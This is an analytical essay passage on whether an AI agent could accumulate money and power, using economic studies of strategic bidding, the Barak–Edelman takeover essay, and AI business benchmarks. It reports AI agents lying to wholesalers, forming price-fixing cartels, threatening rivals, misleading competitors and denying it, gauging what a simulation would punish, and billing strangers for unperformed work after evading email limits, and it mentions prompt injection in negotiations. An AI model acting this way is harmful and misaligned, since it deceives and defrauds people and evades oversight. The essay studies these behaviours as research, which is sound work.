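1. A level-0 player ignores the others. In Texas, this means supplying whatever its contracts still require and offering nothing more at any price.
2. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and makes its best reply to that.
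3. A level-2 player assumes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1. In general, a level-k player assumes that the others are spread over levels 0 to k − 1.

The model usually assumes that players' levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at level h is e^(−τ) × τ^h / h!, where τ is the average level. A level-k player applies the same formula to the others, but leaves out levels k and above and scales up the remaining shares to total 1. If τ is 2, about 14 per cent of players are at level 0, 27 per cent at level 1 and 27 per cent at level 2. A level-2 player therefore believes that a third of the others are at level 0 and two-thirds at level 1. Because players assume that everyone else is at a lower level, they underestimate the competition, but by less as their own level rises.

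A hypothetical example shows how this leads a company to set its price too high. Suppose extra power costs a company $25 per megawatt-hour to produce. It would sell nothing at $45, and 10 more megawatts for every dollar it lowered its price. Its best price is $35, at which it sells 100 megawatts and makes a profit of $1,000 an hour. Now suppose it wrongly expects its rivals to hold back, and so believes it would sell nothing at $61 and 4 more megawatts for every dollar it lowered its price. It will ask $43, expecting to sell 72 megawatts, but will sell only 20 and make a profit of $360 an hour.

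A level-1 company makes this mistake because it expects its rivals to offer nothing extra. Companies at higher levels expect more competition, so they offer more power at lower prices.

Hortaçsu and colleagues applied the model to 99 auctions in the market's second year. The 12 companies they chose owned about two-thirds of the state's generating capacity. For each company in each auction, they calculated what it would have bid at every level from 0 to 20. They then looked for the relationship between a company's size and its τ that brought the predicted bids closest to the real ones.

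The smallest company had an estimated 50 per cent or so chance of being at level 0 and 35 per cent of being at level 1. Only the largest companies bid roughly as an equilibrium model would predict. The cognitive hierarchy model explained 67 per cent of the variation in profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which every company made its best reply.

The levels describe how companies bid. Nobody observed the companies' reasoning, so a company whose staff couldn't see the opportunity would get the same level as one whose staff saw it and decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

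An accident in autumn 2002 provided a more direct test. A large nuclear generator was out of action for about two months, which removed some 2,300 megawatts from the state's supply. The remaining plants could increase output only at steeply rising cost, which gave each bidder more influence over the price. The three largest companies changed their bids as a strategic bidder should. The three smallest did not, although they responded when their own costs changed. They seem to have watched their own plants but not their rivals'. However, they were offering so little power before the accident that they had little to adjust.

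### Whether size or skill came first

In these estimates, size predicted a company's level better than anything else did. One reason is that a larger company has more to gain from good bidding. A market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The city utility in Denton was forgoing only about $20 an hour, or less than $200,000 a year, so it was probably right not to set one up.

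That explanation is weaker for the bigger companies. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that making the best reply, rather than staying out, would have gained each of their 12 companies between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year. The estimates extrapolate from a busy evening hour to the whole year, so they may be too high, but most of the 12 could probably have paid for a trading desk and gained more than it cost.

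The link between size and skill here can't be mainly due to skilled bidders growing, because Reliant and TXU were large before the auction existed. Both were former utilities, from the time when regulated monopolies supplied the state's power. At least Reliant later became good at bidding. This counts in favour of the accumulation strategy, since it suggests that an agent with enough money could acquire strategic skill afterwards. But size didn't guarantee skill, since Central Power and Light had five times as much at stake as the city of Bryan and captured a much smaller share of it.

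Reliant's advantage may have come partly from hiring. When Hortaçsu and colleagues visited some of the companies in 2004, the larger ones had big trading floors, several employees with doctorates, and their own software for calculating bids. Staff at the smaller ones tended to know the engineering of the plant better than the market. The researchers also used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify who had probably been in charge of selling power. Seven of the 12 companies had someone with a degree in economics, business or finance, and these companies had higher estimated levels. Once the model included such degrees, the estimated effect of size fell by almost four-fifths. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 companies and the researchers had to guess at some people's roles.

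If a good bidding team can work for any owner, a skilled company could improve the bidding for plants it buys. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated mergers in which the larger company's team bid for both companies, and calculated how the total cost of producing power for the auction changed.

| Companies merging | Change in cost when the market needed more power | Change in cost when it needed less |
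|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest | +18.4% | +48.7% |

The first merger lowers costs because the merged company makes more sensible offers to sell power from the small company's cheap plants. In the other two, the merged company controls enough of the supply to gain by holding back power to move the price, and this outweighs the benefit of better bidding. The simulations kept the companies' contracts unchanged, so they cover only a small part of what a real merger would change.

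Better bidding also had diminishing returns, with most of the benefit coming when a company began to think about its rivals at all. Raising the six smallest companies to the median company's level of sophistication cut costs by 7 per cent when the market needed more power and by 18 per cent when it needed less. Raising the companies above the median to the level of the largest cut costs by only 3 and 13 per cent in the same two conditions. A company's own profits also rose less with each further increase in sophistication.

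### Choosing which cities to enter

After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition, dozens of new companies had to decide where to build, and they had to predict where their rivals would build before making a large investment. One of them, Teligent, took six to eighteen months to set up in a city, so a company could easily commit itself before it knew who else was coming.

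*Who thinks about the competition?* (Goldfarb and Xiao, 2010) examines the decisions of 96 companies in 234 cities of 100,000 to a million people. Companies needed a state licence to operate, so Goldfarb and Xiao could list those that could have entered each city. In 1998, on average, 25 companies could have served each city and two did. Goldfarb and Xiao also searched company filings, directories and news archives for each chief executive's education and experience.

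They also used a cognitive hierarchy model, but here a level-0 manager asks only whether a city would be profitable with no competitors. A level-1 manager expects everyone else to think that way and enter the attractive cities, and so mostly stays out of them. Managers at higher levels expect some rivals to enter and others to stay out, and can find cities that are less crowded than they look.

Unlike the Texas researchers, Goldfarb and Xiao had no figures for costs or profits in each city, so they had to infer ability from the pattern of entry. They first controlled for what made a city attractive, such as its population and number of businesses. They then estimated how much each expected competitor deterred managers, and which managers were best at avoiding crowded cities. If managers with a certain background repeatedly chose cities with few competitors, the model estimated a higher τ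 for that background.

The average τ was 2.59, which puts about 7 per cent of managers at level 0, 19 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2. Managers with five years in the industry had a τ about 26 per cent higher than those with one year. A degree in economics or business raised τ by about 40 per cent for a manager with little experience, and a degree from a very selective university raised it by about 7 per cent. Education and experience were substitutes. By these estimates, the benefit of a business degree disappeared after about 11 years in the industry, and more experience made almost no difference for managers who had one. At least in this model, people could learn to anticipate competitors through either education or experience.

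Many of the companies failed, especially after telecommunications shares crashed in 2001. Only about 43 per cent of those in the 1998 data were still in the industry in 2002. A company whose τ was half a point higher was about 17 percentage points more likely to survive, but the estimate is imprecise, and τ explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in survival. Survivors with a higher τ also tended to have higher revenue, though the link was weaker and less certain after adjusting for the company's age and number of employees.

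Misjudging rivals seems to have been more dangerous for telephone companies than for generating companies in Texas. A generating company that overestimated its influence on the price missed a sale but could bid again an hour later, while a telephone company that underestimated the competition had already paid for a network that it then had to run in a crowded city. Goldfarb and Xiao draw on two histories of the industry that describe many new companies entering the same markets, and one suggests that these companies had not expected to share the customers.

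The evidence that strategic ability made the difference is indirect. Goldfarb and Xiao calculate τ from the background of the manager and the company, so it could reflect other things that experienced, well-educated managers do well rather than skill at predicting rivals. To check for this, they looked only at the companies that had entered a given city. Among these, a better background was not associated with better survival. This is what one would expect if the managers' advantage lay in choosing where to compete. But the managers might have had inside information about rivals' plans, or rivals might have avoided cities where they expected a well-run competitor. Better companies might also hire managers with better credentials, in which case the manager might have contributed very little.

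By 2002 the average τ had risen to 4.35. The worst strategists may have gone out of business by then, or the survivors may have learned. Companies may also have been able to see where their competitors had built, so they no longer had to guess. The managers' backgrounds had also stopped predicting τ well. Individual companies' τ ranged from 0.76 to almost 10, so some apparently naive companies were still operating after the shakeout. If the rise was real, an agent would face easier opponents in a new industry than in an established one, though it would also have fewer past results to learn from.

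### Whether long-range strategy pays

The Texas bidders had to think an hour ahead, and the telephone companies perhaps a year or two. A takeover plan would probably take longer, and Barak and Edelman doubt that much intelligence can be put to use over such periods. Their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compares long-range strategy to weather forecasting. Good models beat simple ones by a wide margin for the next few days, but small uncertainties grow, and beyond a certain point no model does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same for companies and countries, because these depend on so many people reacting to each other.

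They conclude that AI will have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and much less of an advantage as a chief executive. They also think an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have their own AI systems to help with shorter tasks. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and see no strong reason to expect the AI-run firm to win.

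If this is right, it partly rescues the accumulation strategy. An agent that cannot plan ten years ahead loses little if nobody else can either, and gathering resources in steps that soon show results is close to what the argument supports. But Barak and Edelman count "setting up many companies to earn large amounts of funds" among the things that take long-term planning. They also doubt that superior intelligence helps much in manipulating people, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. If so, an agent would struggle to talk a gatekeeper into giving it access. The example isn't very good, though, because the dog doesn't understand the offer, and many people have become powerful by persuading others.

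Their main evidence about people is a table of average scores on the Swedish army's cognitive test, taken from work by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. The table covers only men.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a firm with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Head of a firm with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Head of a firm with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
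| Member of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 6.8 | 568 |
| Doctor | 7.4 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower, at 6.7 against 7.4. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of large firms are less than one standard deviation above average.

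The test could not have shown what they were looking for. Its scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so even a group of men who all scored 9 would be only about two standard deviations above the average. Among the heads of firms, scores also rise with the size of the firm. Ability may help firms grow, or large firms may be able to attract more able people, as the large Texas companies did when they hired better-trained traders.

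The table also depends on which jobs count as long-range. A reader commented under the essay that scientists can pursue a programme for decades, while many companies worry mainly about the next quarter.

Boards don't choose chief executives by test score. They may care more about judgement of people, stamina, ambition or connections, and someone with enough of these can get the job with a fairly ordinary score. So chief executives' average score is weak evidence of how much a higher score would help them in the job. The test may also fail to measure how well someone predicts what a rival or an official will do.

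There is also evidence that who runs a company matters. In a 2003 study cited by Goldfarb and Xiao, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved between large US companies. The managers took some of their investing and borrowing habits with them, and profits also differed from manager to manager. Companies often change managers when they want to change direction, so part of this might have happened whoever they hired. Barak and Edelman could also accept that leaders matter but reply that success depends on the match between leader and situation. Their own example is Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT.

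A deeper problem with the weather comparison is that wealth has no average to return to. Weather forecasts fade into the seasonal average because the weather stays within limits, so a warm day this week makes almost no difference to the temperature next year. Suppose two investors face the same unpredictable ups and downs, but one earns 7 per cent a year on average and the other 5 per cent. Neither can forecast the markets ten years ahead, but the effect of their small difference in skill compounds every year. After 30 years the first will typically have about 7.6 times the original sum and the second about 4.3 times.

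Barak and Edelman could answer that the predictable part of such growth follows simple rules, like reinvesting the profits, which people can apply as well as any AI. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the extra 2 per cent comes from. In a contested market, it has to come from an edge over other people, which the investor has to renew as they respond. An agent with a lasting edge could therefore grow rich without a long-range plan, which would be of little use without that edge.

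It is hard to judge from human firms how much an AI could increase its advantage by being better than any human. In the Texas auction, a rule that fits in a spreadsheet captured about 99 per cent of the attainable profit, so greater skill could have added almost nothing. Other contests may have no such limit, and the people in these studies differ from one another far less than an AI might differ from all of them. An AI might calculate bids better than Reliant's traders but be worse than an ordinary manager at noticing that a supplier is lying.

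## AI agents in simulated markets

Some Texas power companies bid in thousands of auctions without getting noticeably better at predicting their rivals. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, has built two simulations that put AI agents in a similar position. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine on its own for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Comparing a model's results in the two comes close to a controlled test of how competitors affect an agent's earnings.

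### A year with one vending machine

The agent in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500, enough to pay the $2 daily fee for the machine's spot for 250 days if it did nothing else. The run ends early if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, moves goods from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. According to the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

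The agent has no competitors in the solo version, but its counterparties respond to it. Some wholesalers quote absurd prices or change the terms after the agent agrees to buy. Honest ones still try to get as much as they can. Suppliers also go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. So the solo version already tests some adversarial strategic skill, and the Arena also tests how the agent deals with competitors. Neither version has many gatekeepers, since nobody decides whether the agent should be in business.

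A simulated year mostly tests whether an agent can keep handling routine tasks properly for months, rather than how far ahead it can plan. An agent exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, and few of its decisions require it to look more than some weeks ahead. For example, it has to order drinks every week before they run out. The accumulation strategy is similar in that it requires many small steps, each of which soon shows a result.

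The table gives average final balances as of September 2026, including those for three new models, which come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
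| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Each average comes from only five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives most of them a margin of $1,000 to $2,000 either way, so they don't establish whether Opus 5 or Opus 4.7 is better. The upward trend is much clearer. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and xAI's models went from losing nearly all their money to multiplying it by 21 within a few versions. But newer models sometimes do worse, as Opus 5.5 did compared with Opus 5.

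All of these agents earn far less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than from people playing the game, so it may be too high or too low. Still, it suggests that, at least in this market, an agent can multiply its money by 31 while playing far from perfectly.

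Running costs would also matter for an agent that had to pay for its own computing. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees and the original $500 leaves Astra with a profit of about $14,200 and Sol with about $13,800. The fees eliminate roughly two-thirds of Astra's lead over Sol.

The simulation makes accumulation easier because customers walk past the machine every day, so the agent doesn't have to attract them. Finding customers can be the hard part of a business. AI models invented and ran the real companies listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and those companies had made few or no sales and had all lost money. But the simulation also makes accumulation harder, because an agent with a single machine has little to reinvest its profits in, so its balance grows steadily instead of compounding.

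### Why some models earn more

According to Andon Labs, the best models all keep working at the same rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Working steadily doesn't involve opponents, but getting good prices depends a lot on dealing with them, and here the opponents are suppliers.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) explains why Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

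Some of these are failures to see through a counterparty, and they cost a lot, as we would expect if the objection to the accumulation strategy is right. But an empty machine is not a strategic mistake, and even the failures with suppliers may have come partly from poor memory. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When it reaches the limit, it replaces its record of events with a summary and loses detail. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to summarise more than twice as often. It earned more when Andon Labs turned the effort down, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this was because the model retained details for longer. An agent that has lost track of which wholesaler cheated it can't make much use of opponent modelling, however well it reasons about people.

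Wholesale prices have a large effect on profit. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per can of soda. If it sold each can for $2.00, it would make 65 cents. Getting the wholesale price down to $1.00 would raise that profit to $1.00, an increase of more than 50%.

After its supplier refused to sell at $1.00, Opus 5.5 falsely told another wholesaler that it currently paid $1.00, and that wholesaler matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in front of the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By this standard, all three models that Andon Labs tested in September lied to suppliers.

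This tactic requires little opponent modelling. The agent has to believe that wholesalers will beat a competitor's quote, which is true of wholesalers in general, but it doesn't have to know anything about the particular wholesaler. The tactic is closer to a rule of thumb, and it can be exploited. A wholesaler could notice that the agent's quotes were always about a fifth too low and correct for it, or could ask to see an invoice, though these wholesalers apparently did neither.

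The simulated suppliers were gullible in other ways too. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer while also buying from the supplier's competitors. According to Claude World, a fan site, the model got a 40 per cent discount and then placed only one more order. A real supplier might well have made the discount depend on future orders. So the simulation may exaggerate how much an agent can gain by telling suppliers simple lies, and therefore how far it can get with little skill.

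Lying also did not separate the rich agents from the poor ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance and never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which came second, and Opus 5.5, which finished well behind Astra, both lied.

### Earning beside rivals

The Arena keeps the wholesalers, the refunds and the daily work, and adds other agents with machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and make agreements, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option.

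In September, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games together. Andon Labs had just run each model alone, so these games allow the cleanest available comparison between solo and shared play.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Together the three earned 22 per cent less than they had alone, so competition clearly reduced their profit. But each agent still finished the year with at least 15 times its starting money, even though rivals could undercut it every day. This is the kind of result the accumulation strategy needs. Losing only about a fifth of the money would be remarkable if the simulation made three agents share the customers who used to visit one, but much less so if it sends more customers to a spot with more machines.

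GPT-6 Sol earned the most alone and won three of the four Arena games, so the solo results predicted the winner. They did not predict the order of the other two models, but only $164 separated them. Four games is a very small sample, and if all three models had been equally good, one of them would still have won at least three games about a third of the time. The solo ranking and the size of GPT-6 Sol's lead make luck a less likely explanation here.

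Opus 4.8 also fits the pattern. It did badly alone, and it lost in the Arena to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ranked differently when working alone and when competing. Opus 4.7 earned about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5 when each ran a vending machine alone, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In the Arena, where agents compete, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 did not invent quotes, and it refunded every customer who complained of a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 received hundreds of such requests and paid none of them. Andon Labs' only concern about GPT-5.5's conduct was that it took part in price cartels.

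This reversal, in which GPT-5.5 beat a model with a higher solo balance, is the best evidence in the Arena results that competing takes a skill that running a business alone doesn't test. It's hard to say what the skill was. GPT-5.5 might have predicted its rival better, or just checked the rival's prices more often, or gained more from the cartels.

The opponents were also all AI models of roughly the same generation. None had a long-standing relationship with a wholesaler, a second business to pay for a price war, or ten years' experience of the neighbourhood. A new vending company in San Francisco would probably face rivals with some of these advantages, and the Arena doesn't test how an agent would do against them.

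### Attention to rivals and cheap supplies

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest evidence against the idea that the Arena rewards opponent modelling. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it finished behind both, despite paying close attention to its rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. It also had the most ambitious plans. In one instance, it set out to become a competitor's wholesaler so that the competitor would depend on it for stock and it could dictate the competitor's prices.

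The plan made some sense, because a rival who buys from you becomes a customer, and you profit even from the sales you lose to it. Opus 4.6 had done something similar in an earlier round, selling chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors who were desperate for stock. Futurism reports that it also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Misleading a rival in this way requires some idea of what the rival will believe and do next, so the models can model opponents. However, the Arena results provide little evidence that models that did this more earned more.

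Fable 5 set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon Labs test, in which models draw floor plans from photographs, so it isn't a weak model in general. But it was mediocre at running a vending machine alone, and its cleverness about competitors did not make up for that.

Cheap supplies, however, are worth even more to an agent in the Arena than to one operating alone. Suppose two agents sell the same soda, and one pays $1.35 a can while the other pays $1.00. At a price of $2.00, they make 65 cents and $1.00 per can. If competition pushes the price down to $1.40, they make 5 cents and 40 cents, so the second agent earns eight times as much per can as the first. The second agent can also charge $1.30, take nearly all the customers, and still make 30 cents a can, while its rival can't match that price without selling at a loss. It can do this just by checking the price on the rival's machine,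 without reasoning about the rival's strategy.

Opus 4.8 ignored that information. It priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, explaining in its reasoning that this was "premium positioning". An agent could have avoided this expensive failure to respond to rivals by following a simple rule, such as matching the lowest price as long as that covers the cost. Much the same was true of the Texas power companies.

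In both simulations, most of the visible differences in earnings come from how well an agent buys and how reliably it works. Buying well involves an opponent when a wholesaler overcharges, and agents that couldn't handle wholesalers did badly with or without competitors. The objection to the accumulation strategy therefore applies more to dealing with suppliers than to competing with rivals, though GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 makes this less certain.

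### Price-fixing

Many of the agents colluded with rivals instead of competing with them. In an Arena round early in 2026, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.8 also joined cartels, and after one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

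Some arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose three machines sell the same water, each bottle costs the agents $1, and 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine if its price is $3 or less.

1. Without an agreement, each agent has a reason to go slightly below the others, and the price falls toward $1. Nobody makes much.
2. If all three charge $3, each sells ten bottles and makes $20 a day.
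3. If one of them cheats by charging $2.90, it sells all 30 bottles and makes $57 that day.
4. Once the others notice, they cut their prices too, and everyone's profit falls to almost nothing for the rest of the year.

An agent therefore profits from cheating only if $57 times the number of days before the others notice is more than $20 times the number of days left in the year. If they notice after one day, an agent gains by cheating only in the last two days of the year. If they check prices once a week, it gains by cheating at any point in the last 19 days.

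Members of a cartel don't need to predict one another's prices, because they have agreed on them. They have a smaller problem, which is to notice when somebody breaks the agreement and punish them. Opus 4.8 did this quite well. It often threatened rivals with a price war if they went below the agreed price, and in one message it argued that the rival would run out of money first because Opus 4.8 and its ally had "far deeper reserves". That argument is opponent modelling, since it depends on what a particular rival can afford.

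But game theory suggests that very good strategists would have trouble forming this cartel, because everyone knows when the year ends. On the last day there is no future profit to lose, so every agent should cheat. If they will all cheat on the last day, nobody has a reason to hold back on the day before, and the same argument applies to every earlier day. Yet people in laboratory games of this kind often cooperate until shortly before the end, which can be sensible if the others might too. A cartel that lasts for most of a simulated year may show that its members trust each other, or that none of them has reasoned backward from the last day.

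A cartel also doesn't help an agent beat the other members, because it makes all of them richer. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices in its five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 came last. But for the accumulation strategy, an agent's rank matters less than its balance, because an agent that wants money for some later purpose doesn't need to be the richest vending machine operator.

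The small number of games is again a problem. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same tendency to collude, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in ten.

The models may also behave differently because they know the market isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. It described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 noticed that agents could report one another for unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination wasn't against the rules, and went ahead. On another occasion it turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules". The simulation punished very little, and these agents seem to have been estimating what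 it would punish.

In most countries, competition authorities fine companies that fix prices, and some prosecute the people involved. Emails in which three sellers agree on the price of water would be strong evidence of price fixing. An agent that fixed prices outside a simulation would have to hide it, and would need to judge what customers, regulators and its own partners might notice or disclose. It would avoid a contest with its competitors but enter one with regulators. The Arena therefore makes collusion look like an easier way to accumulate resources than it would probably be in a real market.

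More recent models colluded less. None of the three in the September games took part in a cartel, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. Their Arena balances are therefore better evidence of what agents can earn against real competition than balances from the earlier rounds, when collusion may have raised prices.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents can also avoid a price war without exchanging messages. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. Over repeated rounds, two copies of GPT-4 each set the price for one of two competing firms. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but could not contact the other. Their prices settled well above the competitive level.

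In a standard version of this kind of market, where each item costs $1 to supply, the equilibrium price is about $1.47 if the two firms compete only once. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about $1.92, which earns each firm about 50 per cent more than at $1.47. If one firm dropped its price to $1.66 while the other stayed at $1.92, the first firm's profit would rise by about 22 per cent and the other's would fall by about 40 per cent. Each firm therefore has a reason to undercut the other, but also to worry about the consequences.

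Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales set lower prices than agents whose instructions only stressed long-run profit, though both groups priced above the competitive level. In their notes, the agents that charged more were more likely to express concern about starting a price war.

That concern is a simple form of opponent modelling. The agent expects that if it cuts its price, the other firm will too. A no-regret learner doesn't account for this reaction. But this one belief was enough, and because it applied to almost any competitor, GPT-4 didn't have to work out what kind of opponent it had or what that opponent was thinking.

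However, the opponent was a copy of the same model with similar instructions, and two such agents are likely to be cautious in the same way. A firm that wanted to drive the other out of business, or a new firm charging $1.40, could exploit an agent that kept its price high to avoid a price war. These results show that language models can avoid a contest with a rival that is equally willing to avoid it.

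### Bargaining between agents

Bargaining is harder to avoid than a price war, because an agent has to agree on terms with someone every time it buys or sells. Experiments in which AI agents bargain with one another can therefore show what an agent loses by being less skilled than its counterpart.

The instructions people give their agents affect how well the agents negotiate, even apart from the model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played more than 180,000 negotiations against one another. Warm agents, which were friendly and attentive to the other side, generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of what was being divided. An agent can be warm toward everybody, so warmth is a general habit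 that helps without any study of the particular opponent.

Some entrants used less friendly methods, including prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the other agent's model will treat as an instruction. This can get an agent to reveal its limits, and being warm doesn't protect it. Like the Go program KataGo, an agent with good general habits can still be exploited by somebody who knows how it works.

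Stronger models tend to negotiate better terms. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), had agents haggle over consumer goods and found that people with a weaker agent lost money to those with a stronger one. Some agents also made mistakes without being tricked by an opponent, such as going over their budget or paying more than the asking price.

In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic measured how much a stronger model helps in a market. It gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in an office marketplace, without checking back during the negotiations. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Opus agents sold items for about $2.70 more than Haiku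 agents did and bought them for about $2.45 less. The average price was around $20. People whose agents did worse rated their deals about as fair as other people did, so they don't seem to have noticed.

That difference is about an eighth of the price, far smaller than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, one of which paid wholesalers about half as much as the other. Differences between the sellers probably explain much of this contrast. Vending-Bench includes wholesalers who open with unreasonable prices, hoping someone will pay them, so a poor negotiator can lose a lot of money. A colleague selling an old bicycle has less room to overcharge, because most people know roughly what one is worth.

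Knowing more about the other side doesn't always lead to a better deal. In the grocery negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, agents who knew the other side's limit got worse deals than agents who didn't. Strong models may bargain well mainly because they open with an ambitious offer and concede slowly, which they can do against anyone.

Losing an eighth of the price can still greatly reduce the profit of an agent that makes money by trading. Suppose it buys an item for $20 and sells it for $30. If it does worse on both trades by the amounts in Project Deal, it pays $22.45 and receives $27.30, and its profit falls from $10 to $4.85. If it had expected to resell the item for $25, it would make almost nothing. A weak negotiator can therefore accumulate money where margins are wide, but will have to leave trades with narrow margins to better negotiators.

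## AI agents with real money, accounts and gatekeepers

In the vending simulations, customers walked past the machine every day regardless of what the agent did. Agents that ran real businesses had to find their own customers, and most failed at that long before any competitor had a reason to notice them.

### Businesses without customers

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took charge of a simple iPhone app that was already on sale. The agent had its own computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual card and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. By the end, the app had gone from 61 users to 66 and had earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the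 model.

The agent made some sensible changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection and its trouble with web browsers kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It then paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 people to try the app, and set up the campaign to give them a reason to buy it, in effect paying people to become customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, finally making the app free. It also lost three hours when the web browser used up the computer's memory, a problem it never noticed.

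The agent did better with one human gatekeeper. It wrote to ask the founder of a patient support group if it could promote the app on the group's forum, and he agreed. When a bot check stopped it from posting, it asked him to post the message, and he did. This took very little opponent modelling, probably because the founder had little to lose by saying yes.

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. It told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. According to *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the models made nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running them cost about another $2,800. They sent 2,797 emails, which the company describes as spam, and attracted 11 genuine visitors.

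Qwen 3.8, which offered paid reviews of other people's software, behaved worst. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it paid for a second provider, which blocked it after 113 more messages. It then sent strangers 50 invoices for reviews they had not ordered, partly because Stripe would deliver the invoices by email. Grok did the same on a smaller scale, and together they billed people $12,431 for work the agents had not done. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

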